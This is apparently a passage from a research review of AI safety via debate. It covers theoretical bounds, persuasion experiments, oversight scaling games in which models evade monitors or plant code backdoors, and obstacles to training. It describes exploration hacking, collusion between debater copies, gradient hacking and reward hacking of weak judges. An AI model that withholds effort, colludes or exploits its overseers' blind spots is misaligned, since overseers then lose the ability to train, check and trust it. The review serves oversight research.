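Now an adversary makes the judge miss the decisive argument the first $k$ times it appears. The learner then gets almost no information from a failed argument until it has tried that argument more than $k$ times. With $k = 1{,}000$, the proof gives about 50,000 expected mistakes by the learner in the first 200,000 debates. The learner is therefore wrong in at least 25% of the debates, even though the judge is wrong in at most 0.5%.

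Ordinary online learning is much less fragile. The learner makes a prediction and is then told the supposed right answer, which may be false in $k$ rounds. Lechner and colleagues cite a bound of $k + O(\sqrt{kL}+L)$ mistakes, where $L$ measures how hard the problem is to learn. With $k=1{,}000$ and $L=50$, the bound is about 1,300 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

The adversary does so much damage because it picks which debates to corrupt after seeing the arguments. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, chance decides in advance which third of the debates the judge gets wrong, and each misjudged debate leads to at least 1.5 mistakes rather than roughly $d$. The two examples concern different problems, so they don't prove that random errors always lead to fewer mistakes. The large bound is a worst case, and Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy for cooperating debaters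 that makes no more than $16kd$ mistakes on average.

### How well AI systems change people's minds

A debater who can change the judge's answer doesn't have to find a question the judge already gets wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

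In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for and were paid for about eight hours of research. In a second experiment, 43 of them could train against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

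| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. AI's lead was larger with participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for those who knew more), which is a bad sign for judges who know much less than the debaters.

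Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had proposed keeping statements short, so that manipulating a judge would take many statements and the opponent could expose the attempt. A word limit would probably help, but the limited AI still changed opinions about as much as the coached champions did.

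These experiments measured changes in people's opinions on policy, not factual errors, and a persuader may change someone's mind for good reasons. Also, nobody argued the other side in the conversations.

### When an equal opponent can undo the damage

The natural reply to the persuasion results is that each debater faces an equally persuasive opponent, such as a copy of the same model. Their persuasiveness cancels out only if the honest debater is as persuasive when defending the truth as the dishonest one is when attacking it.

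Kovařík and Carey's analysis of independent evidence can show what happens when the two sides' rhetoric only nearly cancels out. Each argument multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, and the two sides' factors move the odds in opposite directions. Suppose the plain evidence makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the truth, so the judge is 75% confident. The dishonest debater's rhetoric then divides the odds by some factor, and the honest debater's rhetoric multiplies them by that factor raised to the power 0.9 or 1.1.

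| Dishonest debater's factor | Confidence in the truth if honesty is slightly weaker (0.9) | If honesty is slightly stronger (1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 43% | 92% |

If lying and refuting a lie were equally hard, confidence would stay at 75% however persuasive both debaters became. Otherwise, greater capability magnifies a small difference in either direction. The claim that debate can work however much stronger the debaters are than the judge therefore depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judge is human.

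The reply also has to fit within the debate. A misleading claim may take one sentence to make and three to correct, so the honest debater may run out of turns. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) stresses that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. The paper tests whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges on questions with known answers, and notes that even trained judges are prone to anchoring, giving too much weight to the first figure they hear. In its work on groups of judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that judges with lower confidence benefit more from debate, so a confident misconception may be the hardest to correct.

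An opponent that is a copy of the same model may also fail to notice the problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights and training data may make AI systems' mistakes more alike than those of different people. If so, Bob is likely to miss the flaws that Alice misses in her own argument.

Equal skill between the debaters helps even less against a systematic error, because the error always favours the same answer. In the prime-counting debate, both debaters may know that 997 is prime. If Bob can steer the debate to that question and the judge won't believe that 997 is prime, Alice's equal skill doesn't help her unless she can change the judge's mind.

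## Experiments that widen the gap between debaters and judge

The theorems describe perfect play, so they don't predict how often a real judge will be right. Experimenters measure this by pairing strong debaters with a weaker judge and counting correct verdicts. They can put the judge at a disadvantage in two ways. In a *knowledge gap*, the debaters have seen information the judge hasn't, such as the article a question is about. In a *reasoning gap*, everyone sees the same material, but the judge can't work out the answer from it.

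The 2018 theorem concerns a reasoning gap, in which the judge can read the whole question and lacks only the time to search for the answer. Many experiments instead test a knowledge gap, in which only the debaters can read the source article. This is an easier problem for debate, because the honest debater can quote the decisive line and leave the judge with little to work out.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

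Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018, using images instead of language. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the debater arguing for the wrong digit could pick misleading ones.

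| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one digit | Debate, liar may change digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit at the start, just as cross-examination works by fixing Alice's answers in advance.

The paper acknowledges that this experiment replaces "thinks better" with "knows more", so the debaters' advantage was knowledge. But the play was unusually strong. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge freely as it searched. The liar also got nine attempts at each image, one for each wrong digit, and needed only one to succeed.

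The honest debater still lost 11% of the six-pixel debates, probably more because of the judge and the rules than because of weak play. The liar succeeded most often by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the rule kept the honest debater from showing one.

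### Passages the judge can't see

Researchers then moved to QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only the short quotations they chose. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer the questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used longer debates and human judges. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser argues for the right answer in half of the cases, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

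*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters, with people and weaker models as judges. Debates between stronger models helped the weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further. *Confirmation bias* reports a 2024 finding that one-sided advice had the opposite effect, as judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so were wrong more often.

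These results suggest that having an opponent makes the debaters' growing skill helpful instead of dangerous, at least when the judge's disadvantage is that it can't read the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so part of it probably came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate between strong models with weaker models as judges. Their tasks included mathematics, coding and logic, as well as questions about passages hidden from the judge. In the setting closest to the theorem, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge for the answer.

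### Rating the overseer and the overseen

None of these experiments followed accuracy across a long range of gaps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, attempted this by borrowing the Elo system from chess. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which oversees, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles against every other model and receives a separate rating for each role. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

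$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard wins 50% of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, about 24% when it is rated 200 points lower, and about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower.

They then plot these game ratings against a model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that partly reflects how much people like a model's answers. They expect a curve in three pieces. Below some level of general ability $g_1$, a model can't play the game at all and its rating is flat. Between $g_1$ and a higher level $g_2$, the rating rises in a straight line with slope $\alpha$. Above $g_2$, the model has mastered the game and its rating is flat again. With $\alpha=2$, a model that gains 100 general points between $g_1$ and $g_2$ gains 200 points in the game.

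They first checked this pattern on a counting game with a known winning strategy, and most models followed it. For each oversight game, they then chose the simplest version of the curve that fitted the data well. Each of the four games used up to 14 models.

| Game | What happens | How the ratings change with general ability | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer | Both rise, the villagers' faster | 13.5% |
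| Debate | A judge reads three rounds of argument and picks the true side | The judge's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden malfunction in a program | Both rise, the attacker's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | The monitor's rises, the AI's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates come from the fitted lines and assume the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps, which the next subsection explains.

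Debate has by far the highest figure, but its lead over the other games mostly reflects how many outcomes each game has. A judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins one of the other games. At a gap of 400 points, the judge does 1.7 percentage points better than chance.

How debaters' performance changes with their strength matters more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, stronger debaters were neither better nor worse at producing wrong verdicts. Engels and colleagues expected this, because a stronger model argues better for both sides. They found similar results on QuALITY and on a set of logic questions. On a fourth dataset, the performance of both judges and debaters changed little with their strength.

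This is partly good news for a developer, because judges didn't get worse as the debaters' advantage grew. But the judges' accuracy depended on their own ability, whereas the 2018 theorem suggests that strong debaters should let a weak judge perform far above its own level.

The 400-point figures are also uncertain. The tested models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points on Chatbot Arena, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, and estimates for larger gaps are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The debates used only 20 questions from each dataset. The judges also lacked the reference article, so the result mixes a knowledge gap with a gap in general ability. The models were prompted to deceive, and none had been trained for its role. In Backdoor Code, smarter attackers wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

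### Crossing the gap in several steps

Engels and colleagues also ask whether a chain of overseers could succeed where a single one fails. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This resembles amplification, where each round also needs only a small capability gap.

Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose general ability and game ratings rise point for point in both roles. Let $\Delta$ be the total gap, $n$ the number of steps, and $A$ the overseer's head start, meaning how many rating points the game gives the overseer when both players are equally able. The formula then becomes

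$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

More steps make each gap smaller but add another chance to fail, and the head start decides which effect is larger.

| Head start | Total gap | One step | Two steps | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 9.1% | 5.8% | One step, 9.1% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | Two steps, 58% |
| 400 | 1,200 | 1.0% | 5.8% | Six steps, 19% |

If the game favours neither side, the extra step lowers the overseer's chances. With a head start of 400 points and a wide gap, six steps raise those chances almost twentyfold, but the chain still fails four times out of five. Engels and colleagues compare such numbers with the safety standards for other dangerous technologies, such as fewer than one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours.

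In debate, extra steps help little if the debaters' ratings are flat, because the first judge faces equally difficult debaters however small the first step is, and each later step adds a risk of failure. Under the fitted lines, the best number of steps still rises with the gap, presumably because the debaters' line isn't perfectly flat. The experiments tested only single steps, and nobody has run the whole chain. The formula also assumes that steps are independent, though a compromised overseer might pass its faults on to the next.

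### Judges who can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) returns to the reasoning gap. The judge sees both the problem and a proposed solution. A proposer model writes the solution and defends it, then a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Neither has to argue for a side it doesn't believe. The paper compares this setup with consultancy, which has no critic.

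The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns on grids. The study measured macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
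| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

A wider gap in solving ability did not guarantee a larger gain. The first two pairs had almost the same gap, but the critic helped only the first. The third pair had a wider gap and gained nothing. A simpler judge prompt halved the first pair's gain to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

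The experiments succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of repeating it. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. When both conditions held, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad solutions, which matters in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

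The critic's first statement produced the whole gain, and the judge reached the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. In the terms of the 2018 theorem, this is a game of two turns, and more turns gave no measurable benefit in these experiments. The paper acknowledges that, with only five pairs, the two conditions are a hypothesis.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a worse result for debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They argue that a hidden text is a poor substitute for a gap in ability, so they used hard expert questions and judges too weak to answer them. Two strong models answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the 620 cases in which exactly one was right. Each model then defended its answer in a debate of up to five turns.

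| How the judge got help | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who argue separately | 57.0% |
| Two advisers who try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge picking at random would have scored 50%. On average, the judge therefore did no better with debates than by guessing, and did better reading two separate cases. Results ranged from 32.6% to 69.2% across the 12 combinations of judge, experts and dataset. Debate did worst relative to the collaborative method when the judge was weakest. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, probably because they could follow the argument.

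The collaborative method has its own weakness as a means of oversight, because the advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. Always trusting the better of the two experts would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than any method in the table. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and concede that both methods are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. Debate was designed for that case, so their result doesn't settle which method a developer should use with a model that may be lying.

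### People as judges

A person judging a frontier model faces both gaps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this in October 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading an exchange. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

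Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant change, while one-sided advice barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate figures are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. For a group that size, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points, so the final accuracy is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The study shows that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but not that people can judge such debates reliably. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

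Language models that judged debates on the same topics did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B, a far smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and no small open model improved significantly. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief in its instructions, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. A weak model is therefore an unreliable substitute for a human judge, though experimenters often use one because it is cheap.

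Other comparisons are more favorable to debate with weak model judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and climate. A single adviser helped the judges when it was right and badly misled them when it was wrong. Debate's effects were smaller in both directions, especially for the weaker judge.

Skilful presentation can also decide a debate between equal opponents. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people read debates about detective stories and named the culprit. They had not read the stories, so the gap between them and the debaters was one of knowledge. When one side used tactics such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulations that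 had swayed at least one language model, which made them more likely to find an effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may come partly from the stories.

### What a count of verdicts can prove

The 2018 theorem assumes optimal play, and nobody knows how to find optimal play in a debate held in ordinary language. A judge's mistake after a debate between today's models therefore doesn't refute the theorem, since the honest model may have missed the best reply. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, for example, the model with the right answer may have held it for bad reasons. The pixel experiment avoids most of this problem because a search program can explore the possible moves, but its debaters' advantage over the judge is hidden information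 rather than better reasoning.

Successful experiments also prove less than they seem to, because they test only the liars they include. Irving and colleagues wrote that honesty is the optimal strategy if the honest debater wins against *any* liar, which covers lies that no current model would think of. Most of the liars in experiments are models prompted to argue for a false answer, and models that have learned to win may be much harder to beat. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a weaker judge is exploited sooner during training, though an extra round of debate can compensate.

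The debates are also short, typically three rounds, so the experiments barely test what long debates can add. The gaps between debaters and judge are small too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) concedes that pairing a stronger debater model with a weaker judge model may not be enough to imitate the difference that matters. A future system could differ from its human overseers in ways that neither a hidden text nor a smaller judge reproduces.

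None of these experiments tests prover-estimator debate or deliberately includes an obfuscated argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* states that the obfuscation problem doesn't directly apply to its protocol. A critic of a short program can often give an input on which the program fails, and the judge can check it. Programming tasks are therefore good for testing whether weak judges can use criticism, but poor for testing whether long arguments can hide errors.

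Barnes's call for deep debates and very high reliability is partly an objection to the usual measure of success, which is whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing that takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and therefore shallow. Irving agreed that the high standard set her experiments apart from some of the later ones.

An experimenter needs about 770 judgements, half with debate and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%. If debate led to the right answer almost every time, far fewer judgements could show that its accuracy is high, because 29 correct verdicts in a row would rule out an accuracy below 90% at the usual 95% confidence level. Running 29 debates is feasible even if each takes several hours.

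The questions would also have to be ones the judge can't answer alone. In the October 2026 study, three model judges without planted beliefs finished above 90%, but all three had started at 84% or higher. The best result for people was 65.3%, far from the 90% that Barnes and her colleagues aimed for in 2020. A small, deep experiment would sacrifice breadth, because 29 flawless debates about physics puzzles would be weak evidence about how well debate works for contracts or security audits.

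## Whether training reaches the play that the theorems assume

The debate theorems assume players who already play as well as they can. Training starts with a language model that debates badly and adjusts it slightly after each batch of verdicts, strengthening whatever led to a win. The guarantees apply to the trained model only if these adjustments reach the equilibrium in the theorem.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* splits this requirement into three claims:

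- Some pair of models with realistic computing power can play the equilibrium. A proof can establish this.
- Training has settled, so neither debater would gain from a small change in its play. A developer can see this when further training stops raising rewards.
- Neither debater would gain from a large change either.

The third claim is the hardest to support. Algorithms can quickly find Stackelberg equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, which the sketch cites as weak evidence that training could find one too. But a debate in ordinary language is far too large for such a table. Training may also take a long time if a model first has to turn its rules of thumb into explicit arguments.

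### How the type of equilibrium affects training

In the 2026 protocol based on fractional block sensitivity, honesty is a dominant strategy, so it is the best reply even to a half-trained opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* states that training for a dominant-strategy equilibrium is "much more stable and tractable" in practice than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium, but cites no experiment.

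The claim is plausible because a short program can often play Bob's part in this protocol. Alice then faces a fixed opponent, and training her becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

A dominant strategy only has to do at least as well as every alternative, and lying may work equally well against a weak opponent. If Bob always picked the first subclaim, an Alice who lied only about the others would win as often as an honest one, so training on the verdicts would not push her toward honesty.

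The difference in win rate between an honest Alice and a lying one can be small even when Bob samples correctly. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, a skilful liar may win 98.4% of runs while an honest Alice wins all of them, so training has to pick up a difference of 1.6 percentage points. A developer could score each answer over many runs, but every run needs a human judgement.

Prover-estimator debate is harder to train for because Bob's best odds depend on which mistakes Alice can notice, so they change as she learns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to write large changes to a program. Suppose Bob is still overconfident about claims involving empty input files. Alice can then earn rewards by saying that his odds are too high, whether or not her program works. She would learn where Bob is badly calibrated instead of how to write correct programs.

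Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that her rewards always come from debates against a nearly optimal Bob. At a ratio of five to one, five-sixths of the updates would go to Bob, although the developer wants to use Alice.

Training also has to get very close to the equilibrium. In the July 2026 version, an honest Alice receives at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ per debate on average, where $\rho$ is the stability parameter and $d$ the number of rounds. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, this minimum is about 0.004, while the last round alone can change her payoff by up to 1. To guarantee that she answers more than 75% of questions correctly, the theorem requires that neither debater can gain more than about 0.0002 per debate by switching strategy. Her arguments must also be stable on all but about one question in 5,000, and she must know the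 answers to her subclaims equally often.

It would take many debates to tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. An Alice who is right 60% of the time receives at most 0.0023 plus a small margin, about 0.0016 less than an honest Alice. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, this gap would reach twice the standard error after about 16,000 debates. The test also needs a well-trained Bob, because a dishonest Alice may pass it against a weak one.

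### Learning games with too many arguments to list

Game theorists often measure learning by *regret*, which is how much better a player would have done by always using the single best fixed action. If both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium. Standard algorithms for keeping regret low store a score for every possible action, which is impossible when the actions are all the paragraphs a debater could write.

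Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, avoid the list by assuming a best-response oracle, which returns the argument that would have done best against everything the opponent has played so far. Unlike the human-judgement oracle, this oracle represents the AI system's skill.

Exact best replies are not enough, because a learner who always plays them is predictable. An earlier result cited by Chen and colleagues shows that, in general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret using exact best replies. The learner can instead add random noise to every argument's score before picking the best. Total regret over $T$ rounds with $N$ possible arguments then grows only as $\sqrt{T \ln N}$.

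If arguments are 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters) and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, average regret falls to 0.05 after roughly 277,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. But there are $2^{1000}$ such arguments, so an algorithm that scored each one could not finish a single round.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) adds the assumption that each argument in a small, unknown set of $r$ arguments earns more than any argument outside the set, whatever the opponent does. A best reply must therefore belong to the set. The algorithm repeatedly queries the oracle for best replies, collects them in a short list, and then learns only over that list.

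This controls *swap regret*, a stricter measure that compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by consistently replacing some of its actions with others. The bound grows as $\sqrt{T r^3 \log r}$ and doesn't depend on $N$. Again ignoring constants, average swap regret falls to 0.05 after about 920,000 rounds with ten worthwhile arguments, and after about 1.8 billion with a hundred. Swap regret matters most in games that are not zero-sum, so the simpler measure is enough for ordinary debate.

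Both results depend heavily on the oracle. When Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of a thousand ranges, Bob's best reply is to name the range that contains one. An oracle that returned this reply would have to solve the factoring problem that makes the argument obfuscated. The algorithms therefore learn a debate game efficiently if the best reply is already easy to find.

The hidden set can include dishonest arguments. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of it as, for example, all grammatically correct sentences, which include lies. They acknowledge that the assumption may be too restrictive outside settings such as debate, and leave versions for large language models to future work.

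The guarantees also concern average play over training, while a developer deploys the model from the end of training. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who keep switching to whatever beats the other's past moves can cycle through the moves forever, even though each move comes up about a third of the time.

Chen and colleagues added noise to debates on 100 reading questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. They distorted the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. Only the combination significantly increased correct verdicts (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence because they tested three variants, and the experiment involved no training.

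### Debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge

In both of these models the game has fixed payoffs, and learning what the judge thinks is not a separate problem. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who know only that their judge is one of a set of possible judges. In each round Alice proposes a yes-or-no answer, both debaters argue, and they learn only from the verdict and never see the right answer.

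The first problem is what to reward Bob for. In one example with a single question, Alice can use one of two arguments. One is decisive, but she doesn't know which.

| Alice's argument | Verdict if Bob says "yes" | Verdict if Bob says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | The right answer | The right answer |
| Not decisive | Yes | No |

Alice tries the four combinations of answer and argument in random order and keeps the first one that doesn't lose. Suppose Bob wants to minimise the number of rounds he loses in the worst case. If Alice always uses the decisive argument for the right answer, she beats him in every round whatever he does, so by this standard all of Bob's strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with her.

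If he does agree, there is a one in four chance that Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. She then wins every round and never changes. On average she is wrong in at least 250 of every 1,000 rounds.

Lechner and colleagues propose judging Bob by his regret, which counts only the rounds he lost but could have won. He then has to contest every answer, and Alice needs only 1.5 failed attempts on average to find the right combination. More generally, the debaters' combined regret is at least the number of wrong answers, because Bob either refutes a wrong answer, which adds to Alice's regret, or misses a chance to refute it, which adds to his own.

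Ordinary training rewards Bob for each actual win, so it would usually teach him to contest a weak argument. The example is mainly a warning about worst-case losses as a theoretical standard, but it also shows how stable a false answer can be when the opponent doesn't try.

### Opposed and cooperating debaters

The second example uses two kinds of question. One question can come up repeatedly, and the judge always answers it correctly whatever the debaters say. Each of the others comes up only once. The debaters know that the answer to these is always "no", but Alice has to choose between two arguments. If she picks the wrong one and Bob objects, the judge says "yes".

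Alice can't know which argument works for a new question, so if only new questions come up, she can expect to lose half the rounds. No strategy can guarantee better. By the worst-case standard, she therefore does as well as possible even if she also flips a coin every time the recurring question comes up, since she still loses only half her rounds on average.

If the recurring question comes up 1,000 times, she gives about 500 wrong answers. Debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible give at most one, because they learn the answer from the first verdict.

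According to Lechner and colleagues, learning is impossible here for opposed debaters and easy for cooperating ones. The example supports only the weaker conclusion that opposed debaters can meet the worst-case standard without learning. If Alice remembered the first verdict, she would meet the same standard and make at most one mistake. Bob can't stop her, because the judge ignores both debaters on this question.

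For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues also calculate the lowest limit on mistakes that a deterministic strategy can guarantee. They call it the *debate learning dimension* and derive it from a tree of every possible sequence of answers, arguments and verdicts. The learner never sees the right answers, so it has to track how many mistakes it would have made under each judge that is still possible.

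They suggest that developers look into training pipelines with cooperating agents. But their theory assumes debaters who want to be right, and developers can't reward that goal directly because nobody in the model observes the mistakes. If developers could count on debaters to pursue the truth together, they would need debate much less.

The one-off questions are closer to practice. Alice always answers them correctly but still loses half the time, because she doesn't know which argument will persuade this judge. Training on verdicts would penalise her correct answers as often as it rewarded them.

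### What trained debaters have learned so far

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models through self-play to win debates and reported that judges became more accurate. The safety case sketch lists this among the results in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Training has therefore helped at least once, in the setting that is easier for debate.

Training a critic is a simpler version of the same idea. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Shao and colleagues (2025) used a debate-like method at large scale to train models in mathematical reasoning. One model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This partly answers a 2018 objection that a criticism may itself be wrong. But mathematical proofs suit this method unusually well, because a critic can point to one line and another model can check it with little room for opinion.

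The least encouraging training result is still from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where debaters learned to exploit a weak judge more readily than to defend the truth. The theorems don't rule this out, because they compare strategies that players have already mastered.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future training experiments give the debaters different jobs, with one proposing a solution and the other looking for flaws and judging how plausible the evidence is. They also suggest collecting explicit probabilities, for example by comparing how likely each model thinks each step of an argument is to be true. These recommendations come from the theory and have no experimental results behind them.

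### Winning replies that training never finds

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model produces. If the honest reply to a clever lie comes up once in a million attempts, and the model makes 100,000 attempts during training, the chance that the reply ever appears is less than 10%. Rewards could level off with both debaters playing badly, and the developer might mistake this for an equilibrium.

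A model could also withhold a reply on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. The safety case sketch gives the example of debaters who avoid good counterarguments they don't want people to know about. It treats exploration hacking as the main way training could settle on the wrong play, but describes that ranking as mostly a hunch.

| Possible failure | How the sketch handles it |
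|---|---|
| Training gets stuck at a poor but stable point | Has no good evidence against it and hopes that learning theory will provide some |
| A debater withholds effort | Assumes a guarantee that nobody yet knows how to give |
| A model manipulates its own training, known as gradient hacking | Sets this aside by assuming the system is not extremely superhuman |
| The model that imitates the human judge misrepresents people's judgements | Proposes tests to show that it can't deceive, which may not work for very capable judges |
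| Behaviour changes after training | Continues training while the system is in use |

The missing guarantee is that a model isn't passing up large rewards. Proving this is a narrower problem than proving that the model has no hidden aims, because the developer needs to show only that no better play was available.

The sketch lists several ideas for checking whether a debater is holding back. A developer could sample many replies to the same question from a trusted model and keep the best one, which gives a rough minimum for what a stronger model should achieve with more training. Another idea is to keep Alice fixed while training Bob further. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not holding back. But if Bob is a copy of the same model, he might hold back during the extra training too, and her reward would then barely fall even if she had been holding back.

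Other proposals are to use a second model to predict how much reward remains undiscovered, or to look inside the network for signs that more training data would sharply change its play. Researchers could also deliberately build models that withhold effort and test which training methods overcome this. According to the sketch, methods for examining a model's internals will probably be necessary.

Better exploration helps only if the rewards are right. If the judge has blind spots, a debater that explores more thoroughly will find more of them.

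### Two copies on the same side

Both debaters may be copies of one model, so they could cooperate against the judge. Bob might let Alice's false claims pass, as in Lechner and colleagues' example, where he always agreed with her.

The zero-sum reward discourages this collusion. If Bob concedes a claim he could refute, he loses a round he could have won, so collusion is not an equilibrium of the debate game. But training can correct this only if Bob sometimes tries to refute the claim. If both copies always withhold their objections, no update favours the honest reply. A guarantee against withheld effort would therefore also cover this kind of collusion.

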